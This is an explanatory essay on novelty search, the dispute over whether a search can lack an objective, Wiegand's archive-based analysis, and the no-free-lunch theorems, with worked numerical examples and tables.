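# No-free-lunch theorems, inductive bias and whether a search can have no objective

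## Search without an objective, and the objection to it

A search process repeatedly picks candidates from a set of possibilities, observes something about each, and uses what it observed to pick the next. Most search processes in computing have an objective, which is a function that scores candidates by how near they come to a goal, and the search tries to raise that score. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, is an evolutionary algorithm, meaning that it keeps a population of candidates, chooses some as parents and makes slightly altered copies of them. It chooses parents for how much they differ from earlier candidates rather than how near they come to the goal. On some problems it reaches the goal more often than a search that scores candidates by their nearness to it.

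Lehman and Stanley describe this as search without an objective. Critics answer that an objective remains in how the experimenter measures novelty or sets up the problem. A stronger objection is that every search must favour some outcomes, so a search without an objective is impossible in principle.

### Deception

Take a simulated robot that has to reach the exit of a maze in a fixed time, with a small neural network turning its sensor readings into steering. The search space is the set of everything the search could try, which here means all the networks that could steer the robot, not all the routes through the maze. To evaluate a candidate is to run it and record what happens: put the network in the robot, let it drive until time runs out, note where it stops. An objective function (biologically minded programmers say "fitness function") turns that record into a number. Lehman and Stanley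 (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used the obvious one for this task:

f = b − d

Here d is the straight-line distance from the robot's stopping place to the exit, and b is a constant large enough to keep f positive.

A maze can have a dead end right beside the exit, with only a wall between them. In one such maze, the robot starts 10 metres from the exit, the dead end stops 2 metres short of it, and the only open route first leads away to a bend 14 metres from the exit. With b = 20, a robot that never moves scores 10, a robot stuck in the dead end scores 18, and a robot that has reached the bend scores 6. A search that breeds from high scorers will keep the networks that drive into the dead end and discard those that have learned the first half of the way out. This is called deception, because following the score leads away from the goal. The function correctly gives the exit the highest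 score, 20, but it misranks the intermediate steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones.

Their more everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more one pulls, so one has to push the fingers further in before getting out. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that this definition is loose, and it departs from the technical one David Goldberg gave in 1987. It also makes deception nearly a synonym for difficulty, and in a 2021 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 130*) Stanley does treat all hard problems as in effect deceptive. The claim that objectives fail on deceptive problems then risks being true by definition.

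Remedies for deception existed long before novelty search. Some protect variety in the population, and others lead the search through a series of easier goals. Lehman and Stanley objected that these methods are still guided by an objective, and that if the score misleads the search, using it more cleverly may not help.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search changes only the scoring. The experimenter first chooses how to describe what a candidate did. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the robot's stopping place. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, they recorded how far its centre of mass had moved at each second of a 15-second trial. This list of features is called the behaviour description, and the space of all possible lists is the behaviour space. Two networks with quite different wiring count as behaving the same way if they leave the maze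 robot in the same place.

Each new candidate then gets a score for how sparsely earlier candidates fill its neighbourhood:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In this formula, x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of difference. The sparseness, ρ, is the mean distance from x to these neighbours, which come from the current population and from the archive, a stored set of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and, for the maze, used the square of the straight-line distance as dist. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that this is not a metric in the mathematical sense, although people in the field call it one.

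The algorithm adds to the archive any candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold, ρ_min. It then takes the sparsest candidates as parents, randomly alters copies of them, evaluates the copies, and repeats the process.

Suppose, for example, that earlier robots in a corridor stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres, and take k = 2, a threshold of 3, and ordinary distance. A new robot that stops at 1.5 metres has a neighbour half a metre away on each side and scores 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 10, scores 4, and enters the archive. A place's score falls as the archive fills around it, so a robot that stops at 6.5 metres, which would have scored 4 before 6 was occupied, now scores 2 and stays out.

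This calculation doesn't include the position of the exit. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to stop, so the experimenter's goal ends the search without steering it.

Lehman and Stanley raise the worry that the space of new behaviours might be so vast that such a search would wander for ever without finding anything. They answer partly that walls and physics limit what a robot can do, so an enormous number of networks produce only a manageable number of behaviours. They also point to NEAT, the underlying evolutionary algorithm, which starts from small networks and adds connections as it goes, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. A walking robot, for example, first finds different ways of falling over, and once those run out, it can only do something new by staying up for a while.

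### What its authors claimed

In a maze built to deceive, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, against three of 40 for the same algorithm with the distance-based score. In the walking task, over 50 runs each, controllers evolved by novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for those from the distance-driven search. The best controllers travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with the distance-driven search. Lehman and Stanley concluded from results like these that methods that ignore the objective work best on some problems.

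Lehman and Stanley (2011) went further in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, hypothesising that most ambitious objectives give no usable guidance on how to reach them. They offered natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology as examples of searches that produce remarkable things with no final goal. These examples are suggestive at best, because nobody can rerun the history of mathematics with a final goal and compare the results.

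They also cautioned that novelty search is "no panacea", and they did not want readers to conclude that it is "better" than searching for an objective. It does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggested passing its rough solutions to an ordinary optimiser. They expected it to struggle in domains that do not limit the possible behaviours, such as pattern classification. It also does not guarantee reaching any particular goal as problems get harder. Stanley is, if anything, blunter in The Jim Rutt Show interview. He says that a search for novelty may never find anything useful, that its results cannot be predicted, and that having an objective is sensible for goals a single step away, such as getting lunch.

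### The hidden-objective critique

The hidden-objective critique is the charge that a search advertised as having no objective has one built into its novelty measure, judge, representation or domain. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, finds it in the novelty measure. The archive that the search accumulates can improve in a definite sense, by leaving smaller gaps in the space while keeping its members well apart, even though single candidates appear to wander. On Wiegand's view, the objective is an archive that forms an ε-net, meaning that every point of the space lies within a distance ε of some member and no two members lie closer together than ε.

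To test this, Wiegand ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with 50 runs of 500 generations for each setting, and found that coverage stopped improving while the packing measure kept rising. This evidence is weaker than the idea behind it, because Wiegand estimates packing from the largest distance between two archive members, whereas the paper defines it using the smallest, which cannot grow as members are added. An archive that merely spread outwards would score well on the estimate. The idea does not depend on this measurement, and Bowman and Grindrod (2022), who are friendly to novelty search, accept the idea in *Desperately Searching for Something*. They call wide reach and the absence of large holes "meta-objectives", and also ask how anyone decided which space to search.

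That question bears on the behaviour description. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) advises experimenters to describe the aspects of behaviour they consider relevant to the task, and warns that too detailed a description can lead the search into irrelevant regions. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain", and they recorded stopping places in the maze because reaching a certain place was what mattered there.

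The walking experiment supports a more specific objection. Lehman and Stanley squared each robot's displacement, to match the squared distance in their fitness function, and then squared the differences between these values in the novelty measure. Along one axis at one moment of the trial, two robots at 0 and 1 metres contribute 1 to the measure, while two robots at 3 and 4 metres contribute (16 − 9)², or 49. The measure therefore gives far more weight to the same gap when it is further from the start, which favours the task's goal of travelling far. The paper does not compare this with unsquared displacements, so how much it helped is unknown, and robots that simply fall over cannot exploit it.

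Other critics could argue that NEAT's practice of starting with simple networks is a preference in the representation, or that the walls of the maze are guidance from the domain. Where people do the selecting, their preferences are the most obvious source of guidance. Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group ran, let visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Lehman and Stanley treat it as a search with no overall goal, because the ancestors of its cars and butterflies mostly did not look like cars or butterflies. But visitors' taste still guided the search. In 2025 Stanley told Jim O'Shaughnessy, in *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*, that he draws on "my entire life experience" when judging whether something is interesting. He meant this as proof that following one's interest is not random, but a critic can take it as an admission that experience guides the search. Stanley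 and Lehman also use the example of an unplanned discovery by Elvis Presley and his band in the recording studio. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) argues that the band did have a very high-level objective, which was to record a good song.

Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective in evolutionary computation has always described an area of the search space that evolution should head for. They argue that novelty favours no such area, depends on what the search has already met, and changes constantly, so using one word for both would blur a distinction that science needs. Actual usage is less consistent, including their own. *Abandoning Objectives* describes a search "with no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors", while *BR-NS* (2021), a later proposal for novelty search without an archive, uses the phrase "novelty objective" as a matter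 of course. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, say more cautiously that novelty search does not pursue a *static* objective.

### The stronger argument

Each of these charges needs evidence about a particular search. A more ambitious argument does without any:

1. Every search that does better than chance favours some outcomes.
2. Favouring outcomes amounts to having an objective.
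3. So no search that does better than chance lacks an objective.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold and "favour" means the same thing in each. In premise (1), "better" assumes a target, a set of outcomes fixed beforehand whose discovery counts as success, and "chance" usually means drawing blindly, with every outcome equally likely. For a single pick, the premise then follows by arithmetic. If a maze has 100 cells and a search lands on the exit one time in four instead of one time in a hundred, the other 99 cells share the remaining three quarters, so on average each gets less than a hundredth. Over many picks, the premise needs more care, because a search that never tries the same cell twice beats blind drawing with repeats and need not favour any cell.

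A supporter of (1) may also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally when averaged over a suitably symmetric set of problems. But Lehman and Stanley cite the same work for their own side, as a reason to expect no general cure for deception. They also cannot easily defend novelty search by calling it aimless, since they insist that it is not a random walk and that it "explicitly maximizes novelty".

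Premise (2) is about what counts as an objective. A loaded die favours six, but hardly anyone would say it has an objective. But a search uses earlier results to choose what to try next, which a die does not do, and whoever loaded the die probably did have an objective.

If the argument succeeds, it applies to the distance-driven search as much as to novelty search, and also to natural evolution and the visitors to Picbreeder if they do better than chance. No search that beats chance could then lack an objective, so saying that novelty search has one would not distinguish it from the distance-driven search, although the two plainly behave differently in the same maze. The critic could instead adopt a narrower meaning of "objective" that fits only some successful searches. The charge would then be informative if true, but showing that novelty search favours some outcomes would no longer be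 enough to prove it, and the critic would have to go back to examining archives and behaviour descriptions case by case. If Lehman and Stanley accept the broad meaning, however, "without an objective" is false of their algorithm, and they have to say which objective it lacks.

The same question applies to AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions in an archive, as in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Researchers describe some of this work as open-ended, which *Hyperagents* (2026) explains as invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end". Yet *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that most self-evolving coding agents are evaluated on benchmarks designed to measure coding competence. Predicting what such agents will become therefore requires knowing whether an open-ended search can still steadily favour higher test scores.

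## What counts as an objective

People on both sides of this dispute use the word "objective" in at least four senses:

- (a) a target fixed beforehand, which the search works towards, such as the exit of a maze
- (b) the quantity that the selection rule increases, meaning whatever number decides which candidates become parents
- (c) the designer's purpose, or what the person who set up the search hopes to get from it
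- (d) a goal that an observer can read into the behaviour after watching it

When a search scores maze robots by their distance from the exit, all four senses of "objective" coincide. The exit is the target, nearness to it decides which robots breed, the experimenter wants a robot that gets out, and anyone watching would guess that. The senses do not coincide for novelty search, for uniform random sampling, which draws candidates from a list with every entry equally likely, or for a person browsing in a library with no book in mind.

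| | Fixed target | Selection quantity | Designer's purpose | Readable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | No | Yes, distance from earlier behaviours | Usually | Yes, "go where nothing has been" |
| Uniform random sampling | No | No | Usually | Yes, "give every entry the same chance" |
| Library browser | No | Perhaps, how interesting a book looks | Her own, such as a pleasant hour | Yes, whatever her pile of books suggests |

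### Targets and selection quantities

The claim that novelty search has no objective needs defending, because Lehman and Stanley's maze has an exit and they counted reaching it as success. One test is to imagine moving the exit to the other side of the maze. The distance-based search would score stopping places differently and breed from different robots. The novelty score of a stopping place would stay the same, since the formula doesn't include the exit's position.

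Moving the exit could also change how a network steers, because Lehman and Stanley gave their robot four radar sensors that work as a compass towards the exit. In their later experiment on random mazes, they evolved small programs instead of networks, and one instruction tests whether the exit lies within a 90-degree cone ahead. Neither the sensors nor the instruction rewards a robot for getting closer, and a network can just as well use the compass to drive away. But heading for the exit is surely easier to evolve with a compass than without one, so a critic could fairly call this a target hidden in the domain.

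In the later experiment, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes and ran each method ten times on each maze. One method picked its parents at random. It had the same instructions as novelty search, including the compass, but novelty search solved significantly more mazes. The compass therefore can't be the whole explanation, but we can't tell how much it helped because no version was run without it.

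Novelty search plainly does have a selection quantity. Its authors say that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, write it as a maximisation problem. They also give a formula for searches that mix novelty with an ordinary objective function f:

score(x) = w · f(x) + (1 − w) · ρ(x, A)

Here ρ(x, A) is the novelty of candidate x given the archive A, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 this is ordinary objective-driven search, and at w = 0 it is novelty search. Selection increases something at every other value of w, so it would be odd to say that it increases nothing at w = 0.

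At w = 0, the score no longer contains any fixed function of the candidate. Suppose earlier robots in a corridor stopped at 0 and 10 metres, and let novelty be the distance to the nearest of these stopping places. A robot that stops at 5 metres scores 5 and one that stops at 12 scores 2, so the search ranks the first higher. Once 5 is in the archive, another robot that stops there scores 0, and the search ranks 12 higher. No fixed score for stopping places can reproduce this, because it would have to put 5 above 12 and also 12 above 5. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the moving landscape as an important difference from conventional optimisation, but they still call novelty "the objective".

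"Increases" also needs a qualification. When a distance-driven search works, its best score rises over the run. In a corridor with closed ends, novelty search always selects the higher novelty score at each step, but the best score available falls as the archive fills up.

A program can also compute an objective function without selecting for higher values of it. Lehman and Stanley mention a scheme by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg that computes each candidate's ordinary fitness and rewards candidates whose fitness value is rare, whether high or low. Finding an objective function in the code is therefore not enough to determine what the selection rule favours.

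Uniform random sampling has no selection quantity, because no observation affects the next draw. For the same reason, it barely qualifies as a search process. The library browser is harder to classify. If she reads three blurbs and takes the most appealing book, she is choosing by some quantity, even though nobody could write down its formula.

### Purposes and apparent goals

A pollster who samples names at random wants to know how a country will vote. That purpose determines which list the pollster uses, but not which names are drawn from it. If a critic who says novelty search has an objective means only that somebody set it up for a purpose, the critic is right, but random sampling has an objective in that sense too.

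The purpose behind a search can change what the search does, even when nobody has specified a target. *Agent Spaces* argues that the exploration, the diversity and the eventual reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who supplies the behaviour description. If the maze experimenters had wanted robots that save battery power, they might have recorded energy used instead of stopping place. Two robots that reached the same corner by routes requiring different amounts of energy would then count as different, and the search would spread out over levels of energy use. Lehman and Stanley accept something close to this argument, writing that the novelty measure "biases the search in a fundamentally different way than the fitness function". They add that novelty search also suits an experimenter with no clear objective, who wants to collect whatever interesting behaviours a domain contains.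 That is still a purpose, but a loose one that would leave the choice of behaviour description much more open.

Someone browsing in the library wants a pleasant hour, while the librarian who arranged the shelves wanted readers to find related books together. If the browser picks up a book about sailing, the next one she sees is probably about sailing too. The librarian's arrangement guides her even though she hasn't adopted its purpose, much as the walls of a maze guide a robot.

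An observer with enough freedom in describing goals can fit one to any behaviour, so the fact that some goal fits is no evidence about how the behaviour was chosen. For example, someone who leaves a library with three sailing books may be planning a voyage, or may have chosen them because those shelves were nearest the radiator.

### An objective for the whole archive

R. Paul Wiegand, a computer scientist, has made the most precise case that novelty search has an objective, first in a simplified setting in *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (2020) and then with a population of parents in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*. Wiegand argues that the product of a novelty search is its archive, and that each candidate is a possible addition to it. Novelty search seems to have no objective when each candidate is treated as a possible answer to the problem, as in an ordinary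 evolutionary algorithm, because its candidates only become more and more different. Multi-objective optimisation provides a precedent for treating a set as the product, since an engineer who cares about both cost and weight gets back several good compromises instead of a single best design.

To say what makes one archive better than another, Wiegand borrows three definitions from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods. Let A be the archive and ε some distance:

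- A is an ε-cover if every point of the space lies less than ε from some member of A.
- A is an ε-packing if any two members of A are more than 2ε apart.
- A is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, which puts its members more than ε apart.

If a corridor is 10 metres long and ε is 2 metres, an archive of robots that stopped at 1, 4, 7 and 10 metres is an ε-net, because neighbouring members are 3 metres apart and every point is within 1.5 metres of one. Without the robot at 10, the far end would be 3 metres from the nearest member, so the archive would no longer be a cover. An extra robot at 5 would be a metre from the one at 4, which would break the packing condition.

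An idealised novelty search produces archives of this kind. Suppose it starts with robots at 0 and 10 metres, measures novelty as the distance to the nearest member of the archive, and can always find the most novel place left. It adds 5, then 2.5 and 7.5. The members are then 2.5 metres apart, and no place is more than 1.25 metres from one of them. This works in any bounded space, because the highest novelty score available is the distance from the archive to the point farthest from it. The search adds that point each time, so the highest score falls towards zero as the archive covers the space more closely, while the members stay at least that score apart.

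Real novelty searches alter copies of existing candidates and see where the copies end up. They can't jump straight to the most novel place, and Lehman and Stanley stress that nobody knows beforehand how to reach a sparse region. Whether the archive still improves therefore has to be tested experimentally.

In each generation of Wiegand's five-dimensional experiment, a fixed number of parents produced children by random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each coordinate. A child entered the archive if its mean distance from the three nearest archive members exceeded 0.45. The children most distant from the other children became the next parents. Wiegand tried seven population sizes, from two parents and eight children to 16 parents and 32 children, and an eighth version that selected parents directly from the archive.

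In all seven versions with a population, coverage stopped improving and the packing measure overtook it within the run's 500 generations. The version without a population didn't reach that point. Wiegand takes the stall as evidence against the claim that novelty search "diverges", or keeps spreading into new territory forever. Wiegand suggests that a small population can stop representing the outer edge of the archive, where new territory lies, while parents drawn from the archive represent that edge at least occasionally.

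These numbers deserve little weight. Wiegand dates convergence to when packing overtakes coverage, but the flawed packing estimate can only grow, so the estimate itself produces some of the overtaking. The coverage figures are also hard to believe. Wiegand says they come from points sampled in a cube that extends 50 units in each direction from the centre. In five dimensions, that cube has a volume of ten billion. The version with two parents and eight children generated only 4,000 children, and its graph shows no point further than about two units from the archive. Even if every child had entered the archive, balls of radius two around them would fill less than 0.01% of the cube. Either the sampled region was much smaller than the paper states or the graph uses another scale.

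The algorithm is also a simplification. Wiegand measured distance between genotypes, the raw coordinates that mutation changes, whereas Lehman and Stanley compare behaviours. Wiegand defends this choice by saying that the only question is whether an objective exists. That is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the stall about mazes, where walls bound the behaviour space and many networks stop in the same place. A bigger difference is that Wiegand's parents only had to differ from their own generation. Lehman and Stanley also score candidates against the archive, which favours moving away from places the population has already been, so a stall is much less surprising without it.

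The population may keep moving even after the archive's coverage has settled. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports experiments in bounded behaviour spaces and proposes that, after reaching the boundary, individuals keep moving through explored areas because their density is never perfectly even.

Bowman and Grindrod, the mathematicians who call wide reach and the absence of large holes "meta-objectives", use Wiegand's definitions but a stricter admission rule, which requires a new point to be more than ε from every existing member. They point out that averaging over several neighbours can break the packing condition. With Wiegand's settings, for instance, a child 0.05 from one member and 0.7 from the next two has a mean distance of 0.48 and is admitted, despite being so close to the first.

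They also show that the two meta-objectives conflict. When they grew an archive on a plane and chose parents only from its most recent members, which were mostly near the edge, it accepted new points more efficiently. Pushing this too far left holes in the middle and made the whole archive drift. Novelty alone doesn't determine how many holes to accept in exchange for more reach, so somebody has to decide.

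An objective of this kind restricts how an archive's points are spaced but leaves their locations largely open. In the 10-metre corridor, robots that stop at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 metres also form an ε-net for ε = 2, but they share only one stopping place with the net at 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the exit is a narrow door at 6 metres, neither archive contains a robot that found it. Wiegand's claim that novelty search improves something definite is therefore compatible with Lehman and Stanley's claim that it heads for no particular place.

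### Seeking nothing in particular

It may still sound incoherent to search without searching for anything. Philosophers of language have studied a similar puzzle about verbs such as "seek" and "want". W. V. Quine observed that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. There may be a certain sloop that I want, or I may want what he called "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* calls these the specific and unspecific readings. They differ in where "there is a sloop" goes:

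- Specific: there is a sloop such that I am trying to find it.
- Unspecific: I am trying to bring it about that there is a sloop that I find.

Adding "but no particular one" forces the unspecific reading. Oedipus can seek a member of his family, but no particular one, whereas he can't embrace a family member without embracing a particular one. Unspecific seeking is ordinary. The encyclopedia's other example is a driver looking for the exit of an unfamiliar car park with no particular exit in mind.

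A search for something new has no specific target, since any sufficiently different behaviour will do. It still has a condition of success, which a robot fails if it stops where earlier ones stopped. If "nothing in particular" meant that no outcome counted as a find more than any other, the process would be something like uniform random sampling rather than a search. So "searching for nothing in particular" is coherent only if it means searching for something under a general description, as the critic holds.

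Unlike "a sloop", that description fits different things at different times. A reader can ask for "a book I haven't read" on both Monday and Tuesday, but a book she finishes on Monday night fits the description only on Monday. "Something new" is therefore not a fixed target, because the set of things that fit it changes even though the description is fixed beforehand. A critic can get a fixed set back by counting whole reading histories as outcomes, because the set of histories with no repeats never changes. Wiegand's step from candidates to archives works in the same way.

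Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, defended a related idea for human planners. In later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he discusses designing without final goals and compares it to painting in oils, where each patch of colour suggests to the painter what to do next. In his view, what planners call final goals are ways of choosing the starting conditions they will leave to their successors. He thought people could search guided only by general ideas of what is interesting or new. Simon's planner gives up only the fixed end point, and still judges each step and has a purpose, which is to leave successors in a good position.

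The remaining worry is about rationality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The conditions include completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vendrov suggested that if Lehman and Stanley are right, agents that are coherent in this sense and keep stable goals will lose out to incoherent processes that pursue novelty. One reply was that pursuing novelty isn't incoherent.

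A small example supports the reply. Suppose an agent values the number of different rooms it has seen. If it has just seen room A, it prefers to see room B, and if it has just seen B, it prefers A. These look circular as preferences between rooms, but the agent's ranking of sequences is not circular, since "A, then B" and "B, then A" are each worth 2, and "A, then A" and "B, then B" are each worth 1. If someone charges the agent a pound per move, it pays once and then stops because it has seen both rooms.

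An agent that remembers only the last room would keep paying for ever, which is the kind of exploitation that coherent preferences are supposed to prevent. Searches without an archive similarly risk repeating themselves. Salehi et al. (2021), whose BR-NS has no archive, propose measures of how much a novelty-based algorithm cycles through behaviours it has already produced. Even the agent that pays for ever might be coherent if it likes moving and thinks a pound is a fair price. If outcomes are described as whole histories, almost any behaviour can count as coherent, so showing that an agent is coherent in this sense tells us little about it.

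In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) call novelty search "objective-free" and argue that open-ended goals violate completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared. They argue that in evolution there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers, so no single reward number can represent such a goal. They draw on Simon's earlier claim that organisms settle for what is good enough. But a pass mark still ranks every pair of options, because those that pass rank above those that fail and options within each group tie. Settling for good enough therefore doesn't by itself make options incomparable. The argument also doesn't apply to the novelty search algorithm, which gives every candidate a number and can therefore compare any two of them at a given moment.

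Another point in the LessWrong thread is that the searches Lehman and Stanley compared, including novelty search, can't plan ahead, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can. Such an agent might seek novelty deliberately, because what it learns will help with its other goals. And if a search that ignores the goal works better, an agent with a goal has reason to use one. A reply in Vendrov's thread is that this "harnessing" may not last, since evolution has so far favoured organisms whose preferences are easy to exploit. It lasted long enough in the maze for the experimenters to get the robot they wanted at the exit, using a search that did not reward approaching it.

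## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A supporter of premise (1) may cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which cover both search and learning. For search, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every algorithm, including one that picks candidates at random, has the same average performance over all possible problems. An algorithm that beats random picking on some problems must therefore lose to it on others.

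### The theorem for search

The theorem uses six symbols:

- X is a finite set of inputs, which are the candidates a search could try.
- Y is a finite set of values, which are the results a candidate could get.
- f is a function that gives each input in X one value in Y. Each f is a separate problem.
- a is a search algorithm, meaning a rule for picking the next untried input, given the inputs tried so far and their values.
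- m is the number of inputs tried.
- d is the sequence of m values that the search has observed, in order.

Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a observes exactly the sequence d when it tries m inputs on the function f. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and for any m and d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every function f from X to Y. If an algorithm involves no randomness, each probability is either 1 or 0, so its sum is just the number of functions on which it observes d.

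Any measure of performance that depends only on the observed values, such as the best value found or the number of tries before a certain value turns up, must then have the same average for both algorithms. This is true whether high or low values count as good. It follows that a hill-climber, which always moves to the best neighbouring input, is no better on average at finding high values than an algorithm that always moves to the worst one, a result that Wolpert and Macready expected to surprise people.

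The definition of an algorithm includes evolutionary algorithms that learn about f only by trying inputs. It excludes methods that exploit the known structure of partly built solutions. X and Y must be finite, but this is a minor restriction in practice because a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. The theorems count only the number of different inputs tried, not computing time.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ on individual functions. One might beat the other by ten points on a single function and lose to it by one point on each of ten others. Wolpert and Macready point out that someone who cares more about avoiding large losses than small ones could have a reason to prefer the first, even though the theorem holds.

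### Why it is true

There are |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y, where the bars mean the number of members in a set. The proof counts the functions on which an algorithm with no randomness observes the values y₁, y₂, …, yₘ.

It has seen nothing before its first pick, so that pick is the same for every function. One function in every |Y| has the value y₁ there. After seeing y₁ the algorithm makes a definite second pick, which has to be a new input. The functions that remain include every possible combination of values at the untried inputs, so one in every |Y| of them has the value y₂ at the second pick. Each further pick divides the number by |Y| again, which leaves

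|Y|^(|X| − m)

functions after m picks. Nothing in this expression depends on the algorithm. The result extends to algorithms that use randomness, because such an algorithm amounts to a lottery over algorithms that don't.

When all functions are equally likely, knowing the value at one input doesn't help in guessing the value at another. So even from the second pick onward, when a search has past results to use, no rule for using them can improve its choices.

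The smallest interesting case has three inputs, numbered 1 to 3, and values of 0 or 1. There are eight functions, and 101 stands for the one with f(1) = 1, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 1. A fixed-order search tries input 1 and then input 2, whatever value it finds first. An adaptive search also starts with input 1, but then tries input 2 if it found a 0 and input 3 if it found a 1.

| Function | Fixed order observes | Adaptive search observes |
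|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 |
| 001 | 00 | 00 |
| 010 | 01 | 01 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 |
| 111 | 11 | 11 |

Each search produces each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11 on two functions, which matches the formula, since 2^(3 − 2) = 2. The two searches differ only on 101 and 110. On 101, the adaptive search finds two 1s and the fixed-order search finds one, and on 110 these results are reversed. If success means finding at least one 1 in two tries, both searches succeed on six of the eight functions.

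### Sets closed under permutation

Nobody has to solve every possible problem, so it matters whether the theorem also holds for smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that it holds for exactly those sets that are closed under permutation, meaning that relabelling the inputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set or the same one. For example, write each function as its outputs on inputs 1, 2 and 3. The set {100, 010, 001} is closed, because relabelling the inputs only moves the single 1. The set {100, 010} is not closed, because swapping inputs 2 and 3 turns 010 into 001, which is not in the set.

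Under the sharpened theorem, when every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally over that set on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

In a closed set, values already seen can be informative. If a searcher knows that the function is 100, 010 or 001, finding a 0 at input 1 raises the chance of a 1 at input 2 from a third to a half. But it raises the chance at input 3 by the same amount, so the searcher has no reason to prefer either input. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), the key to the theorem is that even when a searcher knows how many of the untried inputs have each value, every arrangement of those values is equally likely.

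If the set is not closed under relabelling of the inputs, some pair of algorithms differs on some measure. Suppose the set contains a function f but not g, a relabelled version of f. One algorithm tries all the inputs in a fixed order, and a second tries them in the order that would produce the same sequence of values on g as the first observes on f. If the measure gives a point for observing exactly that sequence, the first algorithm scores on f, while the second could score only on g, which isn't in the set.

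This measure is artificial, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a difference on a measure that anyone cares about. For {100, 010}, some algorithms do differ on a useful measure, the average number of tries needed to find the 1. Trying the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3 takes one or two tries, for an average of 1.5, while the order 3, 1, 2 takes two or three, for an average of 2.5. Other algorithms still tie on this measure. The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both average two tries.

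For sets that are closed, it's possible to calculate how long a search takes. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tries before a search first hits one of n acceptable inputs:

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

A maze has 100 cells and one exit. The exit is equally likely to be in any cell, and trying a cell reveals only whether the exit is there. Every search that never repeats a cell takes 50.5 tries on average to find the exit. With four exits placed at random, it takes 20.2 tries on average to find the first one.

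### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets. Relabelling the inputs never changes how many inputs have each value, and it can produce any arrangement of those values. Functions therefore fall into classes with the same tally of values, and a closed set has to take in each class whole or leave it out. With three inputs and two values, the classes are:

- {000}
- {100, 010, 001}
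- {110, 101, 011}
- {111}

Four classes can be taken or left in 2⁴ = 16 ways, one of which is to take nothing. That makes 15 closed sets, out of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from eight functions, or about 6%. The general formula, which Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derive in the same way, uses the number of possible tallies, C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The number of non-empty closed sets is

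2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1

For three inputs and two values, C(4, 3) = 4, which again gives 15. The share falls extremely fast as inputs are added:

| Inputs (values 0 or 1) | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 255 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 63 | about 4.3 billion | about 1.5 in 100 million |
| 8 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

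Igel and Toussaint put the share of sets that are closed far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for eight inputs, which doesn't match their own formula. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets.

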